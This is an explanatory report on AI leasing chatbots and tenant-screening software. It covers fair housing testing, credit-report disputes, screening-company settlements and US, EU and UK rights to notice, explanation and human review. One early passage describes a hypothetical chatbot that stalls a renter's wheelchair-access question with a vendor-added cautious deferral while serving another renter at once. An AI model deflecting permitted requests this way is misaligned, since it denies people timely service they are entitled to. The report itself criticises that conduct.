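Discrimination is harder to prove when a broker doesn't reply than when they refuse outright. In a case brought by the Massachusetts Attorney General, a broker allegedly stopped replying to a woman about at least four properties after she mentioned public assistance, a child who would live with her, or both. Any one of those missing replies could have been an oversight. Testers then found evidence that the broker discriminated against voucher holders and families with children, and the broker agreed to pay $15,000. If Ruth mentions her son and gets no reply, she has no other cases to compare hers with.

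The Fair Housing Act requires landlords to make reasonable exceptions to their rules for disabled people, such as allowing an assistance animal in a building that bans pets. A chatbot could in effect refuse such an exception by failing to recognize a request for one. For example, a renter might write that her dog warns her of seizures, and the chatbot might reply with the pet policy.

Chen, the founder of a company that sells AI infrastructure for leasing, describes another possibility in an opinion article. On a Saturday, one renter asks a chatbot about an apartment's balcony and immediately gets photos and an application link. Ten minutes later, another renter asks about wheelchair access to the same apartment, and the chatbot promises that someone will reply on Monday. By then the first renter has the apartment. The vendor probably added the cautious reply to avoid giving wrong legal or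 safety information, but it harms the second renter.

This example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no public case of a leasing chatbot mishandling a disability request. Chen supports the warning by noting that disability accounted for 54.59 percent of housing discrimination complaints in 2024, but that figure covers complaints of every kind, so it is weak evidence about first enquiries. The proposed remedy is still sensible. The chatbot should offer both renters the same application link and viewing times straight away, even if a person has to answer the access question later.

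### Testing a chatbot

Two testers can check a chatbot for discrimination much as they would check a person, by sending enquiries that match except that only one mentions a voucher or a disability. Lawyers at Spencer Fane warn landlords that this testing now takes so little money and organization that almost anyone with access to the website can do it.

A preprogrammed refusal, like the one Open Communities alleged, should appear on the first test. Newer chatbots mix fixed answers with text from a language model, so their replies can change with the wording of a question. If a chatbot wrongly turns away 5 percent of voucher holders, 20 tests have a 64 percent chance of catching the problem (1 − 0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 to reach 95 percent. Phoning one leasing office 59 times would arouse suspicion, but a tester could have 59 chats in a day or two.

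Leasing chatbots are often easier to investigate than other algorithms because they have to answer the public, whereas landlords keep their screening scores private. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, reviewed 15 US legal actions and listed barriers to information among the main difficulties.

A shortage of groups to run the tests may be the bigger constraint. Private nonprofit groups handled 74 percent of housing discrimination complaints in 2024, and HUD handled less than 5 percent, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2025). The alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) describes attempts to cut these groups' federal funding, which forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. Complaints handled by the groups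 and the Justice Department fell from 24,001 in 2024 to 20,805 in 2025. The alliance represents these groups and wants the money restored, but its argument that fewer complaints don't mean less discrimination is reasonable, because closed offices can't take complaints.

### How automation changes the harm and the remedy

When human leasing agents refuse vouchers, investigators have to work out how widespread the refusals are. Before suing Fulton Grace Realty, a large Illinois company, fair housing groups investigated whether the refusals came from one or two agents or from the whole business, according to a press release from Legal Aid Chicago. Legal Aid Chicago says the company will retrain more than 400 leasing agents under the settlement. Some of them may still refuse vouchers afterwards.

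A single software setting can exclude every renter with a subsidy. The Massachusetts investigation of Tenant Turner began after a management company mistakenly selected the option to disqualify these renters. Rios reports that the company discovered the error only when a renter who had been denied a viewing contacted it. An employee told to turn away every voucher holder might have questioned the instruction, but the software applied it automatically. The other renters it blocked could have assumed that the exclusion was legal and looked elsewhere.

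A company that changes this setting after an objection still has to change it everywhere. Tenant Turner agreed to remove the filter in Massachusetts in 2022, yet in January 2024 its site still carried listings that excluded voucher holders in Philadelphia and Memphis, which both ban such discrimination. The technical work was presumably minor, so the delay probably had more to do with where the company felt legal pressure.

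Stored conversations help most when they state the reason for the refusal. In two tests in September 2023, Tenant Turner's screen no longer mentioned vouchers and instead cited "one or more of this property's rental requirements". The testers knew the voucher was the reason because the listings still excluded vouchers. If the listings had not mentioned vouchers either, a renter could not have learned the reason from a saved copy of the message. Only a matched test or access to the software's settings would have revealed it.

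Automation therefore probably makes blunt refusals easier to prove and correct, while vague ones can affect just as many people without anyone noticing. Landlords could catch many blunt refusals by regularly asking their own chatbot about vouchers at each address and checking the answers against local law. This wouldn't have helped Richardson if Harbor Group intended the refusal, as the lawsuit alleged, but a similar check of the booking form would have caught the Massachusetts manager's mistake before any renter did.

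## Disputing a refusal before the home is let

An applicant may lose an apartment because a screening report is wrong, even if the leasing chatbot answered every enquiry fairly. Correcting the report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act often takes a month or more, and the landlord is free to let the home in the meantime.

### From the notice to a corrected file

The procedure starts with the adverse action notice, which names the screening company and gives Ruth 60 days to request a free copy of her file.

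The copy has to show the information in her file and where it came from. But the act doesn't require the company to disclose risk scores or predictors, so it can leave out the score that decided her application. If the company does include the score, it doesn't have to fully explain the calculation.

Ruth checks the file against her own papers and tells the company what is inaccurate or incomplete. The dispute is free. The company normally has 30 days to reinvestigate, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during those 30 days, so she should send all her evidence at the start. The company must then correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. If it stands by the record, she can add a short statement of her side to the file.

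The wait can be longer when the screening company is a reseller, which merges information from other reporting companies and keeps no database of its own for producing new reports. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the screening company RentGrow, sets out the deadlines. A reseller has five business days to determine whether it caused the error, and must correct its own errors within 20 days. If it didn't cause the error, it forwards the dispute to the company that supplied the record, which then has 30 or 45 days. Five business days is a calendar week, so Ruth could wait 37 days, or 52 with the extension.

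After a successful dispute, the applicant can ask the screening company to notify every landlord who received the old report in the past six months. But the act doesn't require a landlord to hold the apartment during a dispute or to reopen the decision afterwards.

A dispute also covers only whether the report is accurate and complete. If the report correctly shows that a landlord filed an eviction case against Ruth and that the court dismissed it, there is nothing to correct, even if the owner rejects everyone with a filing. Her complaint would then be about the owner's rule, which the dispute procedure cannot address.

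### A dated example

Suppose Ruth's report lists the eviction case but leaves out the dismissal, so she has something to dispute. The dates and times below are hypothetical.

| Date in 2026 | Ruth's dispute | The apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 1 | She applies at 6:10 p.m. and receives a refusal at 6:25 | Still available |
| Tuesday, June 2 | She asks the screening company for her file | The manager invites another applicant |
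| Thursday, June 4 | She is waiting for the file | The other applicant signs the lease |
| Monday, June 8 | The file arrives and she notices the missing dismissal | Let |
| Tuesday, June 9 | She sends a dispute with the court's order | Let |
| Tuesday, June 16 | The screening company, a reseller, forwards the dispute to its supplier | Let |
| Thursday, July 16 | The supplier corrects the record on its last permitted day | Let |

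Automated systems can refuse an applicant within 15 minutes, though that is faster than Findigs' median of 3.4 hours. Letting an apartment in three days is plausible where demand is as high as reported for Dwelly's British properties. Many apartments take longer, and if the one Ruth applied for were still empty in mid-July, the manager could choose to reconsider her.

In the example, the correction arrives 45 days after the refusal and six weeks after someone else signed the lease. A shorter reinvestigation deadline alone would not have saved the apartment. Even if the supplier had corrected the record on the day Ruth disputed it, she would have been five days late, because she spent the first week waiting to see her file.

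Ruth's best chance was probably to send the court's dismissal order directly to the manager on the evening of June 1. She might think of this because she knows about the old case. An applicant whose report contains a stranger's record wouldn't know what to send, because the notice doesn't have to identify the record that caused the refusal.

Job applicants have a stronger right under the same act. *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants' Data*, which covers a case about hiring software, explains that an employer who plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first warn them and give them a copy. If landlords had the same duty, Ruth would have had the report before the refusal and could have answered it while the apartment was still available. The landlord would have had to wait a little, which is a burden when other applicants are ready to sign, but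 a much smaller one than waiting six weeks for a reinvestigation.

Disputes sometimes reverse a refusal. According to a Department of Justice complaint, one RentGrow report listed 15 criminal charges across seven records, and RentGrow determined that the applicant did not meet the landlord's criteria. The applicant replied that none of the records was theirs. All 15 charges came off the report, and the result changed from denial to acceptance. The complaint doesn't record how long this took or whether the apartment was still available.

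### What the wait costs

Ruth still needs somewhere to live while the supplier investigates. Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Tenant Screening Report Errors* sensibly advises applicants to handle the correction and the housing search separately, but that means applying with a file that is still wrong. If she applies for one apartment a week from June 8 until the correction, she will make six more applications at a total cost of $300 ($50 each), and every one could fail for the same reason.

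Switching to a landlord who uses a different screening company may not help, because that company may buy records from the same supplier. It may also have its own copy of the court record, which would stay wrong after the first company corrected its file. Ruth can reduce the risk by asking each manager, before she pays, whether a dismissed case would count against her. A manager can answer that quickly, but an AI leasing agent built to collect applications may not be able to.

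Temporary housing could easily cost more than the fees. Suppose her current lease ends on June 30 and she and her son move to a motel at $80 a night. By July 16 they will have spent $1,280, almost a month's rent on the apartment she lost, and she will still have to find another one. She may instead have to accept worse terms from another landlord. The Justice Department lists higher rents, larger deposits, longer searches and extra fees among the harms that inaccurate reports can cause. The screening company and the landlord pay none of these costs, so neither has much financial reason to hurry.

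### Federal cases against screening companies

Federal agencies can punish screening companies for careless reporting, and since 2018 they have reached at least four large settlements.

| Company | Year | What the government alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage | 2018 | Matched applicants to criminal records too broadly, with no procedures to check the results | $3 million |
| AppFolio | 2020 | Lacked reasonable procedures for accurate criminal and eviction records until at least April 2019 | $4.2 million |
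| TransUnion and its rental screening subsidiary | 2023 | Reported inaccurate and incomplete eviction records | $15 million |
| RentGrow | 2026 | Listed single cases several times, withheld its sources and mishandled disputes | $2.25 million |

RealPage used its own software to compare housing applications with criminal records, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settles Fair Credit Reporting Act Action*. Legal Newsline's *FTC: Texas company to pay $3 million* reports that the FTC objected to the "broad criteria" used for matching and the limited filters applied afterward. Rental Housing Journal's *Tenant Screening Company to Pay $4.2 Million Settlement Over Inaccurate Background Reports* summarizes similar allegations against AppFolio, which also covered eviction records.

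The FTC and the CFPB brought the TransUnion case together. Of the $15 million, $11 million was for consumers and $4 million was a penalty. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado also placed the company under a lasting injunction, so future violations could bring it back before a judge.

RentGrow's case shows most clearly how a dispute can fail even when the applicant is right. The complaint alleges that the company listed one eviction case as several entries, for example by showing the filing and the judgment separately. In one report, an applicant with two records appeared to have six. Suppliers had often grouped the entries correctly, but RentGrow's formatting separated them. When applicants complained about duplicates, RentGrow labeled the disputes "invalid" and neither investigated them nor forwarded them to its suppliers.

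RentGrow also rejected disputes about records that had changed after it prepared the report. A reseller has to pass on such disputes even if the report was accurate when it was made. In January 2024, well after the FTC had started investigating, RentGrow began forwarding disputes about duplicates and updated criminal records. According to the complaint, it continued to reject disputes about updated civil court records. Eviction cases are civil cases, so a tenant whose case was dismissed or sealed after the report was prepared could not have had the report corrected by disputing it with RentGrow.

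RentGrow also used address histories and middle names from a LexisNexis database to link applicants to court records, but it did not name the database to people who asked for their files. If the database contained a wrong address, an applicant could dispute the resulting match but would not know where the mistake came from, and the next company to use the database could repeat it.

Some applicants won their disputes but gained nothing. When RentGrow removed a record but the applicant still failed for another reason, it told the applicant that it had notified the property of the update. In fact, it told the property only that the screening result had not changed. A manager who learned that one of two eviction records was false might have reconsidered, and an applicant who knew that RentGrow had not told the manager could have phoned.

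RentGrow neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company* (2026) describes the order, which requires RentGrow to prevent duplicate entries, disclose the sources of its address and name data, and stop misleading applicants about what it tells landlords. RentGrow must also report on its compliance within a year, and the order lasts ten years. A court has since entered the order, according to GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations*.

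The ban on duplicates will probably help applicants most because it works before the landlord sees the report, while better handling of disputes mainly helps with the next application.

The four settlements are small for the industry, totaling about $24.5 million, or roughly 2 percent of what landlords spend on screening in a year. A court can impose up to $4,983 for each knowing violation, so RentGrow's penalty equals the maximum for about 450 violations, though the company has thousands of client landlords. The penalty goes to the Treasury, so the applicants whose reports were wrong get none of it. Private lawsuits and the cost of changing procedures add to the pressure on companies, but the government alleges that RentGrow had received complaints about these errors since at least 2018 and changed nothing until the FTC investigated.

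In an earlier case with an even lighter penalty, the screening company First Advantage SafeRent paid $100,000 after the FTC accused it of rejecting people's requests for their files and failing to recheck information they had disputed.

### The CFPB since 2025

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its 2024 opinion on background screening and its opinions on name-only matching and applicants' access to their files (Metrey, 2025, *Regulatory Reversal*). Metrey, a lawyer, warns that some companies may feel emboldened to return to matching on names alone.

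CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the opinions without questioning their content, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the agency may restore some of them. An applicant's lawyer can still make the same arguments in court, but without a current agency opinion to support them.

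The fall in enforcement matters more. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that the agency has started one new enforcement case since it adopted its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically. The agency also dropped 57 percent of its existing cases, and its staff shrank by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026. These figures cover all of consumer finance, so they don't show how many screening cases the agency would otherwise have brought.

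Federal enforcement continues. The FTC voted 2–0 to refer the RentGrow case to the Justice Department. But the FTC had the CFPB as a partner in the TransUnion case, which produced by far the largest payment and most of the money for applicants. Metrey expects states to take on some of the enforcement, which would make applicants' protection depend more on where they live.

### When an AI agent's findings count as a consumer report

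All these rights apply only if there is a consumer report. An AI agent also produces its own information, such as a warning that a payslip looks forged, and it is often unclear whether an applicant can dispute that information.

In the CalMatters commentary *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), Dillon Forst, a logistics coordinator in California, described a related problem. He and his wife were expecting a baby and had applied to an apartment community in San Diego County. They received an approval email and signed lease documents, but the community still would not accept their proof of income. An employee admitted a calculation error, yet the problem remained unresolved. Forst could not inspect the software, though he could check the arithmetic because he had spent eight years as a licensed mortgage banker.

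This is one applicant's testimony, without the landlord's side, and it doesn't establish that AI made the error or the decision. It does show that an applicant can know exactly what is wrong, and have a staff member agree, without finding anyone who can fix it. The mistake was in the processing of the couple's own documents, so there may have been no screening company to dispute it with.

The act defines a consumer report as any communication about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living that the recipient will use to decide on something like a job or a home. That would cover almost anything an agent might write about Ruth, but the communication must come from a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply such reports to others. Whether the finding is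 a consumer report therefore depends mostly on who produced it and for whom.

| Finding about Ruth | Who produces it | Is it a consumer report? |
|---|---|---|
| "Payslip doesn't match payroll records" | A screening company, which sends it to the manager | Probably |
| "Flagged for fraud at another building" | A vendor that shares warnings among its customers | Probably |
| "Monthly income $3,300" | A vendor's agent, from payslips Ruth gave the manager | Unsettled |
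| "Vague about her job and slow to reply" | A vendor's agent, from her messages to the manager | Unsettled |
| "Vague about her job and slow to reply" | The manager, who read the messages | No |

This classification applies the statute's wording to examples, and a court could disagree with it. The unsettled rows matter most for AI agents, because much of their work is reading documents and summarizing messages. A vendor can argue that it only supplies software, which the manager uses to evaluate Ruth, as they might use a spreadsheet. Ruth can reply that the vendor's model did the evaluating because, unlike a spreadsheet, it decided what to look for.

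The closest test is a pending hiring case. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. They argue that its "Match Score" is a consumer report (ZwillGen, *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA*, 2026). Both had applied through websites that used Eightfold, and neither got an interview. They also allege that Eightfold compiled personal data without the required disclosures or consent, and that its software labeled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human saw their applications (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

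Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April, arguing that the act doesn't cover software that analyzes information people have provided for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also draws on other sources, but the company says it does not "scrape social media and the like" (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). If the plaintiffs can prove that Eightfold adds outside data, it will look much more like a traditional reporting company. The case was still ongoing at the start of October (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026), and no court appears to have ruled on the motion.

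TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that courts should not stretch a decades-old reporting law to cover AI developers, and that legislators should settle the matter. The argument has some force, since Congress wrote the act in 1970 for companies that compiled files and sold them. But the act also uses the words "assembling or evaluating", and a scoring product can fairly be described as evaluating people for a fee. It is harder to tell whether Eightfold supplies its scores to employers as third parties or merely gives them a tool for producing their own.

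Federal agencies offer little help with that question. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025), the CFPB had departed from the FTC's 2011 guidance by interpreting the act to cover algorithmic scores used on workers. It withdrew that interpretation in May 2025, along with other guidance.

If Eightfold wins because it analyzes only what applicants submit, vendors of leasing agents will have a strong argument that the act doesn't cover their agents' findings either. If that argument succeeded and the manager rejected Ruth only because the agent had misread her biweekly pay as $3,300 a month, she would have no right under the act to a notice, a copy of the figure or a reinvestigation. If the manager also relied on her screening report, she would get a notice, but it would direct her to the screening company. She could spend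 six weeks correcting her eviction record and never learn that the agent had understated her income.

A win for the plaintiffs would help future applicants more than it would help Ruth get this apartment. Vendors would have to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, which might prevent some errors. Applicants could see and dispute what an agent had recorded, but they would still face the same 30 days. The dispute process also suits some findings better than others. Ruth can prove with her payslips that she earns $3,575 a month, but it is hard to see what document would prove that she was not "vague about her job".

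## Legal rights to notice, explanation and a human decision

Rights under US credit-reporting law depend on who produced a finding about an applicant and for whom. Other laws give applicants rights when software made or influenced the decision. These laws could help Ruth challenge an AI agent's misreading of her payslips even if the agent's findings do not count as a consumer report.

Some of these rights stop applying when a person is genuinely involved in the decision, so it matters what counts as involvement. Suppose the agent records Ruth's income as $3,300 a month, recommends declining her and drafts the refusal. An employee of the property manager clicks "approve" without opening her file, and the software sends the refusal.

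| Law | Trigger | What the applicant receives | When | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | A covered business grants or denies housing without human involvement | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal | Notice before use; explanation normally within 45 days | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Software materially influences a decision about a lease | Notice, an account of the software's role, correction and human review | Notice before use; account within 30 days of the decision | Attorney general |
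| EU data protection law | A solely automated decision has a serious effect | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | Usually within a month of a request | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act | A decision relies on a high-risk system | Notice and an explanation of the system's role | Probably from December 2027 | National authorities |
| UK data protection law | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Usually within a month of a request | Data protection regulator and courts |

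### California

Businesses must comply with the automated decision-making regulations under California's consumer privacy law from January 1, 2027. Significant decisions under the regulations include those about housing, according to National Law Review. The regulations cover only the "provision or denial" of housing, so a refusal counts but a higher deposit may not.

The regulations apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. The test for human involvement, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The employee who clicked to approve Ruth's refusal may have had the knowledge and the authority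 but did not analyze anything, so the regulations still apply to the refusal.

Before the manager used the software, Ruth should have received a notice explaining how it works, what part people play, and how to opt out. After the refusal, she could ask how the software had processed her information and what output it had produced. The answer should include the $3,300 figure.

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The choice matters in housing because an opt-out could let a person review Ruth's application before any refusal, whereas an appeal starts after one, when the apartment may already be taken. A landlord who wants quick decisions has a reason to offer the appeal instead.

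Many landlords are also too small for the regulations to cover. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the regulations apply only to a business that has annual revenue of about $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. At a rent of $1,400 a month, a landlord would need about 1,670 apartments to reach $28 million. A manager whose only income was 8 percent of the rent would need nearly 21,000. Ruth's owner, with three units, is almost certainly exempt, and her manager may be too.

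California's privacy law also exempts most uses of consumer reports that federal credit-reporting law regulates. An error in Ruth's eviction record would probably fall under the federal law, and the agent's misreading of her payslips under the state regulations. If both contributed to the refusal, she might have to follow two procedures, each with a different company.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it to June 2026, and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The legislature dropped requirements including impact assessments and a duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law consists mostly of rights to information, correction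 and review.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It includes residential leases and has no minimum business size, so it would apply to both Ruth's manager and an owner of three units who used the software directly.

The act applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The software doesn't have to replace the human decision-maker, so a landlord can't avoid the act just by having an employee approve each refusal.

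The act exempts tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review. The agent might have qualified if it had only listed the amounts on Ruth's payslips, but it also labeled her income as below the requirement and recommended refusal. The act also excludes routine scheduling and customer service triage, unless they materially influence someone's access to housing. Offering one renter a viewing on Tuesday and another on Thursday might or might not have that effect.

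A landlord must give notice before using the software, though a prominent public posting is enough. After a refusal, the landlord has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct the data and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The employee's click would not meet these requirements, so Ruth could still request a human review.

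The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the act takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would bar landlords from explaining a refusal by citing only "internal standards or policies". Landlords would have to give the main reasons, disclose any score behind them, and identify any fact that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. The department would also presume that human review is commercially reasonable for serious and irreversible denials of a basic need such as housing.

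Under the August draft, a landlord would have to finish the review within 45 days of the request. Suppose the manager refuses Ruth on January 4, 2027, and takes the full 30 days to send the disclosure. If she requests a review that day, February 3, the answer could arrive as late as March 20, 75 days after the refusal.

The August draft also contains an unusual safeguard, which would require the landlord to suspend the refusal during the review "where possible". This might require the manager to hold the apartment, but the draft doesn't explain what suspending a rental refusal means. The suspension could work only if Ruth received the disclosure and requested a review before another applicant signed. Software that can refuse her in 15 minutes can send the disclosure just as quickly, so landlords could easily meet a short disclosure deadline for automated refusals. It is unclear whether the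 final rules will keep the suspension.

### What counts as influence in Colorado

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible tests for material influence. Under both, the department would start by presuming that the software influenced a landlord's refusal if it recommended refusing the person and the decision-maker reviewed that recommendation. The landlord could rebut this presumption by showing otherwise.

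Under one test, a landlord could have relied on evidence that the decision-maker never viewed the software's output. Read literally, that test could have helped a landlord whose employee clicked "approve" without even reading the recommendation. The other test requires an independent review of substantial information by someone with the knowledge and authority to decide, so an employee who did not open the file can't meet it.

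The department chose the second test in its October draft, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). A landlord could still argue that the presumption never arose because the employee didn't "review" the recommendation. That argument would probably fail, because the recommendation alone determined the outcome, which satisfies the act's own definition.

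Fixed cutoffs are a harder problem. AFSA (2026), the lenders' association, asked the department to accept a consistently applied rule, such as a minimum credit score, as evidence that the rule, not the software, decided the case. Crenshaw reports that the October draft recognizes such cutoffs. This is sensible when ordinary code compares a correct number with a published limit. But Ruth's manager could argue that she was refused because of the $3,500 income requirement, even though she met it and the agent got her income wrong. The final rules should treat a cutoff as independent of the software only if the software did not produce the figure compared with it.

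Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rights, and must give a business 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The 60-day requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act will be in force for only half of that year, but it covers jobs, loans, schools and insurance as well as housing. Crenshaw reports that the department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". If Ruth's manager ignores her request, she can complain but can't sue under the act.

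The act does give some protection to small landlords who have to accept a vendor's standard terms. In discrimination cases under state law, it allocates fault between the software's developer and the business that used it, and it voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

### Other states and the federal challenge

Privacy laws in more than a dozen other states let people opt out of some automated profiling used in decisions about housing, though several cover only decisions made entirely by software. Minnesota also lets people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it, and find out what they could have done to get a different result. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reevaluated. Connecticut added similar rights in July 2026, including a right to correction and reevaluation specifically for housing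 decisions.

Neither law is limited to decisions that software makes alone, so Ruth would probably keep her rights even if a person made the final click. However, both laws have exemptions for smaller businesses and for data that federal credit-reporting law covers, and neither requires the landlord to hold an apartment for her.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's 2024 law by name and directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding these rights.

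The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the case could delay the act replacing it. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. The suspension has had little practical effect so far, because the new act doesn't cover decisions made before January. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the compliance date in both Colorado and California.

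### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a home would probably have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If a landlord relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

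The regulation doesn't define human involvement, but European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Approving a refusal without opening the file is a clear example of a token gesture.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some decisions that a person formally makes. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

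The judges ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could demand an explanation from a lender that didn't know how the score worked, but not from the scoring company, which did know.

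This is nearly the opposite of the US ruling that CoreLogic did not cause the Arroyos to be refused because the landlord had made the decision. The courts were applying different laws, but a European screening company could not rely on the landlord's formal control in the same way. The European ruling would probably apply if a landlord there routinely followed the score, as many Californian landlords told TechEquity they did.

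The SCHUFA ruling would help Ruth less with the agent's misreading of her payslips. SCHUFA was a separate company that decided how to produce its scores, whereas a vendor that runs an agent on the manager's instructions may legally be only a processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf. Ruth would then have to bring her claim against the manager, and the result would depend on whether the employee was meaningfully involved in the decision.

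### Explanations after Dun & Bradstreet

In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found that she could not afford it.

The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Handing over an algorithm or complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person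 can see.

This kind of explanation could be very useful to Ruth. If the manager told her that she would have passed with a recorded income of $3,500, she would know that something was wrong, because she earns $3,575. She wouldn't need to know anything about language models. But companies normally have a month to answer such requests, and can take up to two more months if a request is complex. A correct explanation could easily arrive after someone else had rented the apartment.

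In November 2025, the European Commission proposed specifying that the contract exception can apply even if a person could have made the decision. This would give landlords more freedom to automate but keep the right to human intervention.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or produce credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, but it does not name private tenant screening. According to the act's introductory text, credit scoring is on the list partly because a score can determine whether someone gets a home.

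A credit score used to choose tenants is therefore probably high-risk. An agent that compares income with the rent might also be evaluating creditworthiness, while one that ranks renters by how quickly they reply probably isn't. A vendor can claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

If a system is high-risk, the landlord must tell applicants about it and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Applicants seriously affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the system's output, whether or not a person approved them.

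The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as most screening software, from December 2, 2027, and to systems embedded in products from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, Cooley reports. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it probably won't apply until those requirements do.

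### Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the version of Article 22 that Britain had kept after leaving the EU, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organizations can now make solely automated decisions for most purposes without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions, but strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The government wanted to make automation easier while keeping safeguards for the people affected.

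A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can define meaningful involvement more precisely by regulation. Someone subject to a significant automated decision must be given information about it and be able to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

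Approving a step without reading it would almost certainly fail this test. That could matter to a letting agency like Dwelly, whose staff approve many steps with one click. If an employee agrees to drop an applicant without reading anything, the applicant should have these rights. It is less clear whether the rights apply when the system leaves an application out of the batch it sends to the landlord, because the applicant may not know that a decision was made.

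The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, since it came after Brexit, but they can take it into account. A British applicant therefore has a less certain claim against a scoring company whose customer makes the final decision.

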